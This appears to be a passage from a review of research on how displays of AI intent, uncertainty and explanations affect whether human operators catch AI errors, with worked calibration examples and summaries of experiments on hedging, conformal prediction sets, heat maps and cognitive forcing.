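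The opposing argument is that operators have limited attention, and the information they need depends on the person and the moment. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles and found that people's information needs vary in specificity, complexity and urgency. Developers want to know about a model's internal operations, while end users want to know about its results and behaviour. A screen that serves everyone may be too crowded for an operator with 20 drones. On this view, the screen should show the proposal and a short reason, and give more detail on request.

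The experiments above do not settle this, because the researchers decided what each participant saw, so the results can't show how often people would have opened the same information themselves. A reasonable compromise is to keep visible the few assumptions that operators are most likely to recognise as wrong, such as what equipment each drone carries, and to put the full calculation behind a button. The designer then has to predict which assumptions those are. Operators' past corrections could help, but only for errors that somebody caught.

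A third option is for the system to adjust the detail itself. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, propose a design space, a structured set of choices, with three dimensions:

- Transparency is what the agent communicates: its current state, its reasoning or its future plans.
- Abstraction concerns when it communicates and on what scale: an immediate action, the next few steps or the overall goal.
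- Modality is how it communicates: for example by sight, sound or touch.

An operator could need different combinations from the same drone during one search. Before take-off, the operator has time to read reasoning about the overall goal, such as why the planner chose the north shore. If the drone swerves to avoid a helicopter, a tone and the words "avoiding helicopter" are enough. Li and colleagues recommend more detail during planning and when uncertainty is high, and brief cues during execution, especially when time is short. Bystanders, people sharing a task and people sharing control also need different messages. For example, a walker on the beach needs to know where the drone will land, but not how much battery it will have left.

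Li and colleagues also number their levels differently from Chen and colleagues. They put goals under level 2 and planned actions under level 3, while Chen's model has both under level 1. Participants in two studies that report a benefit from "level 2" may therefore have seen different things, so a designer should check what each study displayed before relying on the label.

Their most ambitious recommendation is that the system should estimate the operator's situation awareness during the work, partly from eye movements, and add detail when awareness drops. Busy operators would then not have to ask for help. But gaze doesn't reliably show understanding, as with the radiologists who looked straight at a gorilla without noticing it. If the software wrongly infers that the operator has understood, it may remove the detail that would have revealed an error. The operator would also have to learn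 that a missing warning can mean either that all is well or that the system is showing less.

Li and colleagues also suggest reducing the detail shown as operators gain experience. That suits a stable system, but after a software update an experienced operator's mental model may be outdated. Their paper presents a way to generate and compare designs, but does not test whether adaptive displays help people catch errors.

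The 2018 paper on Chen's model extends it so that the operator can correct the agent's reasoning as well as read it. An operator who sees that one of the planner's three constraints no longer matters could tell it to ignore that one. In the kayak example, the operator would mark drone 1 as having a heat camera and get a new plan. Without this ability, the operator can only reject the proposal, and the planner may make the same mistake on the next call.

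### Advice in the controller's own style

Explaining unfamiliar advice takes up the operator's time, so another approach is to give advice that resembles the operator's own solutions. Air traffic controllers often have several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart, and they prefer different ones. One controller may turn the slower aircraft behind the faster one, while another may change both courses slightly. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) showed controllers their own earlier solutions, disguised as advice from a machine. The controllers accepted these more often than solutions in a different style, but still rejected some of their own.

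The European project MAHALO, which ran from 2020 to 2022, studied whether AI for air traffic control should match how its users work, explain its advice, or do both. The researchers recorded how controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator and used the recordings to model their preferences. In later simulations with professional controllers, the AI's advice followed either the individual controller's style, the group's typical style, or the software's own optimised solution.

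The researchers also varied how much the display explained. The simplest version drew the proposed course. A fuller one added a diagram similar to the ring with triangles that Borst and colleagues tested. The fullest also explained the advice in text.

Controllers responded differently to different styles of advice, and their responses varied a good deal from person to person. Neither matching the advice more closely to the controller nor explaining it more fully consistently made controllers more willing to accept it, so a designer can't assume that a personalised system will need less explanation.

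Acceptance is also a poor measure of oversight, because a controller who accepts bad advice counts as a success. Matching could make bad advice harder to catch. If a controller habitually leaves too little room behind a climbing aircraft, an AI trained on that controller's decisions will tend to do the same, and its advice will look right to the controller.

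## Showing how uncertain the AI system is

When bad advice looks right to a controller, a sign that the system is unsure may be the only thing that prompts a check. The sign helps only if the system's estimate of its own uncertainty is accurate, the display conveys that estimate, and the controller acts on it sensibly. Most experiments test only some of these conditions, so a display that works well in a laboratory may still work poorly with a real system whose estimates are wrong.

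### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Nobody can check this on a single answer, so researchers sort many answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use this formula:

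ECE = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin, and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose an AI system reads 100 scans, and its scores fall into two bins:

| Bin | Scans | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 90% | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| Low | 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The system is overconfident in the high bin and slightly underconfident in the low one, but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses only the size of each gap.

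A low ECE does not make a score useful. The system is right on 71 of the 100 scans, so if it displayed 71% beside every scan, its ECE would be zero, but the radiologist could not use the scores to choose which scans to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a statistic called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If all the scans in a bin have the same score and ties count as half, the AUC here is about 0.56. If an engineer recalibrated the system to display 75% instead of 90% and 65% instead of 60%, the ECE would fall to zero, but the AUC would stay at 0.56 because the scans would still be in the same order.

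Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish confidence from uncertainty in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. Confidence is the probability that a specific answer is correct, while uncertainty is how widely a system's beliefs are spread over the possible answers. Suppose a system gives pneumonia a probability of 50%. The remaining 50% may all belong to heart failure or be spread over ten rare diseases. Confidence in pneumonia is the same in both cases, but uncertainty is lower in the first, where a single further test might settle the diagnosis.

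### What the displays show and how people misread them

A percentage is short, but the reader has to know what it refers to. If a coding agent displays 95%, that could be the chance that its next step is right or that the whole task is. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36%. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, also suggest that people may read both 85% and 99% as "high chance", although an 85% prediction fails 15 times as often as a 99% one.

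*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) explains that error bars are ambiguous because the same bar can stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. Many people also assume that two overlapping confidence intervals always mean there is no significant difference. They may also ignore the bar because it is an extra mark beside the estimate.

An interval gives a range and the chance that the outcome falls within it, for example "8 to 15 minutes, 95%". People sometimes misread its ends. When a weather forecast gives an interval for the day's highest temperature, some take the lower end to be the night's low. An interval also fixes one level of risk, which may not be the level the reader cares about.

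A density curve shows the whole distribution, but reading a probability from it means judging an area, which people do badly. A quantile dotplot replaces the curve with dots that people can count. The software divides the predicted distribution into, say, 20 equally likely slices, places a dot for each, and stacks the dots that fall close together. Each dot represents a 5% chance. If a plot of predicted bus arrival times has two dots to the left of eight minutes, there is about a 10% chance that the bus will come before then, and a rider who can accept missing one bus in ten should reach the stop by that time. Someone new to the display might mistake the dots for 20 past buses.

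Hypothetical outcome plots are animated displays that show one possible outcome after another, such as a bus arriving after 9 minutes, then 12, then 10. Kay and colleagues cite work by Hullman and colleagues in which people estimated some probabilities more accurately from these plots than from error bars. But people have to watch many outcomes to make a precise estimate. An operator who glances at the screen for a second sees only one outcome and could mistake it for the prediction.

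A prediction set lists several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method of building these sets so that they contain the right answer as often as the designer chooses. Suppose a hospital wants sets that include the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time:

1. It runs the model on 99 past cases and notes the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis in each.
2. It finds the cut-off that 90 of the 99 cases reach. Say it is 20%.
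3. For each new patient, the screen lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 20%.

A larger set of diagnoses means the model is less certain. For example, if the model gives pneumonia 55% and heart failure 30%, the set contains both, but if it gives pneumonia 95%, the set contains only pneumonia.

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble past ones, and it is an average over all patients, though it can easily be mistaken for a statement about an individual patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) itself explains a 95% set by saying that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". But if one patient in six has a rare disease, sets could reach 90% overall by containing the right diagnosis for 98% of patients with common diseases and only 50% of those with rare ones. A doctor who suspects a rare disease should therefore trust the set much less than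 the 90% suggests.

### The bus experiments

The best-known tests of these displays use bus arrival times, which people have to plan around without knowing exactly. Kay and colleagues recruited 541 people, about 90% of whom already used the Seattle bus app OneBusAway. Each saw four displays: a density curve, a dotplot with 20 dots, one with 100 dots, and a row of stripes. In one scenario, they were thinking of getting a coffee before catching the bus and had to estimate the chance that it would come within ten minutes.

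People's estimates varied least when the display showed 20 dots. For a true probability of 50%, these estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which made them about 1.15 times as precise as estimates from the density curve, a modest gain. Showing 100 dots gave no clear gain over the curve, perhaps because people no longer bothered to count. People were also most confident with 20 dots, with an average rating of 81 out of 100, compared with 73 for the next-highest display. Only with the 20-dot display did more confident people tend to make smaller errors, though the link was weak.

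Fernandes and colleagues tested whether people who read probabilities better also make better decisions. They analysed data from 408 people, who each used one type of display to decide 40 times when to go to the bus stop. In one scenario, people earned 8 coins for each minute spent watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. After each decision, the computer drew the bus's arrival time at random from the predicted distribution and showed the result. To avoid rewarding luck, the researchers scored each choice by its average payoff, as a share of the best possible average.

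By the last trial, people shown 50 dots reached 97% of the best possible payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people shown only a single predicted time (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). Their decisions also varied less. People shown a cumulative plot, whose height gives the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, did nearly as well.

Text worked less reliably. Some people saw a sentence giving a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. When the stated chance was 60% or 99%, they did nearly as well as people with 20 dots. When it was 85%, they hardly improved over the 40 trials and did about as badly as people with no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues think one sentence describes only one level of risk, and people can't adapt it when the consequences of missing the bus change. They do not conclude that 85% is a bad number in general.

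We can learn a lot about displays from these results, but not whether real systems have good estimates to display. The computer drew the arrival times from the same distributions that people saw, so the predictions were perfectly calibrated. People also knew the payoffs and got immediate feedback 40 times. A grid operator may face a given kind of overload twice a year and never learn how a different decision would have turned out.

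Showing uncertainty can lead to better decisions than having the software weigh the risks and recommend the best action. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads before possible frost. People who saw probabilities made better decisions than people who were told the best decision. A recommendation that is right on average will sometimes lead to salting a road that never freezes, and after a few such cases people may stop following it.

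### Confidence scores and prediction sets beside AI advice

Operators weigh AI advice against their own opinion, so a low confidence score improves their decision only if they know something the AI does not, or can find it out. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people struggled with the same cases in which the AI had low confidence, so the scores did not improve their decisions. The paper also reports that feedback on how well an AI has performed can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when the stated confidence is accurate.

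An AI's certainty also seems to affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, and this effect was larger than the effect of the advice being correct. The differences were small, at most about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but they would make it slightly harder to catch errors the AI makes with high certainty.

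AI advice can hide an operator's own doubts even when it comes without a confidence score. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that in one study, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the time, and access to AI advice nearly eliminated these refusals. In a later study, AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence. A radiologist who would have asked a colleague may therefore give an answer instead. A display of the AI's uncertainty has to overcome this effect before it can help.

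Prediction sets have done better in at least one careful trial. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify objects in awkward photographs, emotions in online comments, and the kinds of thing named in sentences. One group worked alone, one always saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw conformal sets. The researchers matched the two kinds of set to contain the right answer about equally often. In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed sets of three, although sets did not always make them faster than people working alone.

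The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, so they may have helped by removing wrong options as much as by signalling uncertainty. Cresswell and colleagues also withheld the model's ranking and probabilities from everyone, so the trial can't show whether a set is better than the most likely answer shown with its probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way to use a set. A doctor who sees "pneumonia or heart failure" can't tell from the set which is more likely, or how strong the contrary evidence must be before choosing a third diagnosis.

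### What readers of AI answers think the model knows

A chatbot usually expresses its confidence through its wording. In Steyvers and colleagues' main experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from language models and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the probability the model had assigned to it. The journal version appeared in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025), but the models are older: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

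The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates had an AUC of only about 0.6. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a designer who adds explanatory text for transparency may increase misplaced trust.

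The researchers then had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. When the researchers kept only the answers whose phrase matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this with existing data and did not test a chatbot that chose its wording this way.

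In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer after reading the model's. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but did not make their answers more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. A programmer who can run a test to check a doubtful answer is in a stronger position.

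### Hedging phrases and highlighted words

*Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most participants had help from an AI search tool that was right on half of the questions. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but..."). Participants' overall accuracy was 64% with no hedges, 73% with personal ones and 68% with impersonal ones, though the difference between 64% and 68% was not statistically significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, at 74%.

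The table shows how often people's final answers were correct:

| Hedge | AI right, not hedged | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, not hedged | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. Hedges helped because people relied less on hedged answers and, after personal hedges, did more of their own searching. On these figures, a personal hedge raises accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the hedged answers are wrong, and an impersonal one only if more than about two fifths are. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a tool that is right 95% of the time should not hedge every answer.

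Small changes in how a system words its uncertainty can greatly affect how much people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, but on those that began "I'm pretty certain it's" 80% of the time. A model that alternates between the two phrases only for style would change how often people rely on its answers. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends hedges, including ones with a number, such as "I am 60% confident that". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with the system's actual users.

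Highlighting doubtful words should be more useful than hedging a whole answer, because it shows people which parts to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions, half of which the AI had answered wrongly. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had given them.

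None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram made people less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to check them. They clicked on sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information. They may have felt that the diagram meant the answers had already been checked.

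The three displays differed in both their method of estimating uncertainty and their level of detail, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference. A more basic weakness is that the shading reflects how predictable a word was, not whether the claim is true. For example, a model may assign similar probabilities to "physician" and "doctor", where the choice hardly matters, but a very high probability to a wrong dose.

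In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), many programmers disliked a single score for a whole code suggestion because it would not help them find errors. One preferred not to see "a sea of color" and would assume that any code without a highlight was fine. The threshold for highlighting therefore matters, because an error with uncertainty just below it would look safe.

### Confident errors

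The main objection to displaying confidence is that an overconfident model gives its mistakes high scores, which makes them harder to catch. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is one reason their displays did not improve accuracy. Hu and colleagues report that, on one set of short factual questions, every model tested was less accurate than its stated confidence implied. They say overconfidence persists because most tests mark answers as simply right or wrong, so guessing scores at least as well as answering "I don't know", and training with the same kind of reward makes calibration worse.

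The 100 scans show when the objection holds. The system makes 29 errors, 15 of them in the high-confidence bin. If a radiologist has time to recheck 40 scans and chooses the low-confidence ones, they will include 14 errors. A random 40 would include about 12, so even this overconfident score is slightly better than choosing at random. But if the radiologist could have picked 40 scans containing 20 errors by eye, following the score means missing six more. The "90%" also implies that the other 60 scans contain about six errors when they contain 15, which could lead a hospital to decide that nobody needs to recheck them.

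One option is to recalibrate the scores on the hospital's own cases, so that the screen shows 75% instead of 90%. The radiologist would then know that a quarter of those readings are wrong and could ask for more time. Recalibration requires the true diagnoses, which may take months to establish, and a change in the patients or the scanner can make the scores inaccurate again.

The screen could instead show a track record, such as "45 of the last 60 readings with this score were right". That fits the finding that people respond more to feedback about performance than to stated confidence. A record for similar cases is better than one for the whole system, since information about overall accuracy made people worse at judging the mammograms in Kunar's experiment.

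Another response is to show what data the system lacks, without reducing it to a score. Blackwell, Church and colleagues (2018), in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Designing Technologies to Support Human Problem Solving*, call this approach "computer says don't know". One of their prototypes places police body-camera video inside a plain 3D model of the street. When a person walks out of the camera's view, the software leaves a gap rather than drawing a figure where that person has probably gone. The gap prompts the investigator to look for another recording. The approach works only for gaps that the software can detect, so it does not help when a model assigns 95% probability to the wrong diagnosis.

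## Explanations of AI advice and whether they help people catch errors

A radiologist who sees "90%" beside a diagnosis knows how sure the system is but not why. An explanation adds a reason, such as a coloured patch over part of the lung. Researchers hoped people would notice when the reason made no sense and reject the advice, but in most experiments people haven't done so.

### What goes on the screen

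Explanations of AI advice usually take one of four forms:

- Feature weights show how much each input counted. A loan officer might see that a low income took 12 points off an applicant's score.
- Heat maps, also called saliency maps, colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the output.
- Similar past cases show earlier examples that resemble the new one, such as three moles with known diagnoses.
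- Written reasons range from one sentence to a long chain of steps.

Software can show the weights a simple model actually uses, but it has to estimate them for a complex model. LIME, a common method, does this by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case.

### A model of apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a linear model of apartment prices in New York. Its simplest version counts $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then applies a fixed adjustment that is the same for every apartment. Leaving out the adjustment, the sums for two of the apartments they used look like this:

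| | Ordinary apartment | Unusual apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms (not used by the model) | 1 | 1 |
| Bathrooms × $350,000 | 1: $350,000 | 3: $1,050,000 |
| Square feet × $1,000 | 788: $788,000 | 726: $726,000 |
| Sum | $1,138,000 | $1,776,000 |

The model values the unusual apartment $638,000 higher, even though it is smaller. It adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms, which few buyers would pay in a one-bedroom apartment. A user who sees the weights can work out that the error arises because the model adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are.

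In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices. Some saw the model's weights, others saw only its predictions, and one group had no model. People who saw the weights of the simple model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. A repeat with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

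Two further experiments suggest why. When 1,000 people priced every apartment before seeing the model, showing them the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the last experiment, with 800 people, the weights again made people worse at correcting the model, except for those who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Someone who checks the model's arithmetic will find it correct, but may not notice that the apartment is unusual.

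The weights did help the researchers work out which apartments the model would get wrong. Such a display may therefore be more useful to a safety officer looking for weaknesses before a system goes into use than to an operator handling one case after another.

### Explanations that increase agreement

If an AI system is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they stop thinking about the answers themselves. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. About 100 people completed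 each version of each task.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words that most influenced the AI were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

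On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader may stop at the praise if the AI highlights it. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote an argument for every option, and the arguments for wrong options also persuaded people.

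Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and become wary of it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. As with the hedged chatbot answers, people could doubt the AI without knowing the right answer.

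### Making people think before they see the advice

Perhaps people don't read explanations carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. The method comes from medicine, where it includes checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

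The table shows how often people picked out the right ingredient to replace:

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen its advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting. It also does not show how much of the fall from 49% to 8% came from the explanation, because every suggestion came with an explanation.

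Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals. Judging from the figures, when the AI was correct, people were right about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. That gap is too small to be sure it is real. If it is, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI is right more than about 80% of the time. A hospital might still accept lower accuracy if missing a tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

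People also tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them resist bad advice, which is another reason not to choose an interface by user ratings.

### When checking costs less than doing the work

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people sensibly accept an AI's answer without checking its explanation when checking takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

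The highlighted path measurably reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but not in the small or medium ones. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, but a person can follow a highlighted path fairly quickly and see whether it crosses a wall.

When the researchers wrote out the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. The words contained all the information needed to catch the error but took a lot of work to use. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, so people's effort depended partly on the reward.

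In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. We can learn little about real systems from this result, because software that can detect a path through a wall could reject the answer itself. The highlighted path is the more useful example because people have to check it themselves.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person working with an AI system only to the extent that it makes the system's answer easier to verify. For the two to do better together than either would alone, the person must be able to tell in each case whether to accept the answer. Most explanations describe how the system reached its answer, which doesn't establish whether the answer is right. A system may have a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It may also have a bad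 reason for a right one, which may lead the person to reject good advice. Even someone who is not misled still has to do the task from scratch.

By this argument, the same kind of explanation can be useful for one task and useless for another. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia. But a highlighted compliment isn't enough to judge whether a film review is favourable, because the reader has to know what the rest of the review says.

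Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, explanations helped people and AI do better together than either did alone, and these were the same five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people check the AI's advice. In three others, including one that showed people similar past cases, people and AI also did better together than either did alone, but this was true without explanations too. However, Fok and Weld could see the results when they judged which explanations allowed checking, which may have influenced their judgments. The maze studies are stronger evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues directly varied how much effort checking took.

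The argument also fits the apartment experiments, where people can use the weights to spot a suspicious price but not to work out the right one. It fits the meal task too, even though the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and the starchy one was missing from the list whenever it was wrong. To notice the omission, people had to look for the starchiest item on the plate, which was the task they had started with, so the explanation saved them no effort.

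The book review results fit this account less well. The highlights didn't prove whether the AI was right, yet people caught more of its mistakes with them. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by exposing an obvious blunder, but they think this is rare. It may be more common when the operator is better at the task than the AI.

A designer can often make an answer easier to check by changing what the explanation covers. Suppose the question is which of a maze's three exits is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, but Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. The table of switching options for the power grid worked the same way.

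Some predictions can't be checked when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime next year. If Fok and Weld are right, no explanation will do much to help a judge spot a wrong prediction of this kind.

### What the pooled experiments add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

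The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis found both patterns with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
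| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People also seemed to gain more from AI when creating something, such as a text or an image, than when choosing among options. On average, human-AI pairs lost performance when choosing, and their gain when creating was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to the results, and neither did showing its confidence. This would be expected if few of the explanations made answers easy to check.

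Most of those experiments predate today's language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published in *AutoAnalysis* a successor limited to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

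In this comparison, people's gains over working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation. The finding is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Even if the explanations caused the larger gains, they may not have helped anyone catch an error. When an AI is more accurate than its users, an explanation that makes them accept more of its answers will also increase their gains. This is a real possibility, because the analysis also found larger gains over people working alone when the AI performed better than they did.

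### Heat maps on medical images

A heat map could help a radiologist catch an error by showing that the software based its diagnosis on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the scan. That works only if the maps look different when the software is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two models on chest X-ray data from one US hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions by each model on new X-rays from that hospital, another US hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam.

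The hottest point on the better model's heat map fell inside the diseased area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for the single point radiologists were asked to mark.

The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped predict which decisions were wrong. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence improved AUC by at most about 0.01. For one model, maps that concentrated more on the chest went with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Vietnam. A rule of thumb learned at one hospital could therefore mislead a radiologist at another.

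In Vietnam, 57% of the findings that this model reported were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would have cut that to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps would have cut it to 50%. Chapagai and colleagues recommend monitoring such systems by their confidence rather than their heat maps. But their measure of concentration is crude, because a map that highlights the wrong lung still counts as concentrated on the chest. A radiologist might notice that error, but the study had no human readers.

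Studies of people reading medical images are smaller, and their results are not encouraging. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) showed physicians one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. With the most effective format, a box around the finding and a written report, 32% of diagnoses were still false and 20% were partly false.

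A poor heat map can also discredit a correct diagnosis. In one case in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), the AI correctly identified a tumour as malignant. Seven of eight readers thought its heat map focused on the wrong region, and seven kept their original verdict that the tumour was benign. This is an instance of Fok and Weld's right answer with a bad reason. The paper presents the case as an example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

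Some clinicians dismiss heat maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged heat maps for a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), Simkute reviewed the literature and found that experts are often frustrated by explanations and do not engage with them.

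### Written reasoning from language models

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, which gives people something to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people inspect reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several documents. The researchers planted one error in some of the reasoning, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, and asked people to find it.

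| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step by step | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Split into smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

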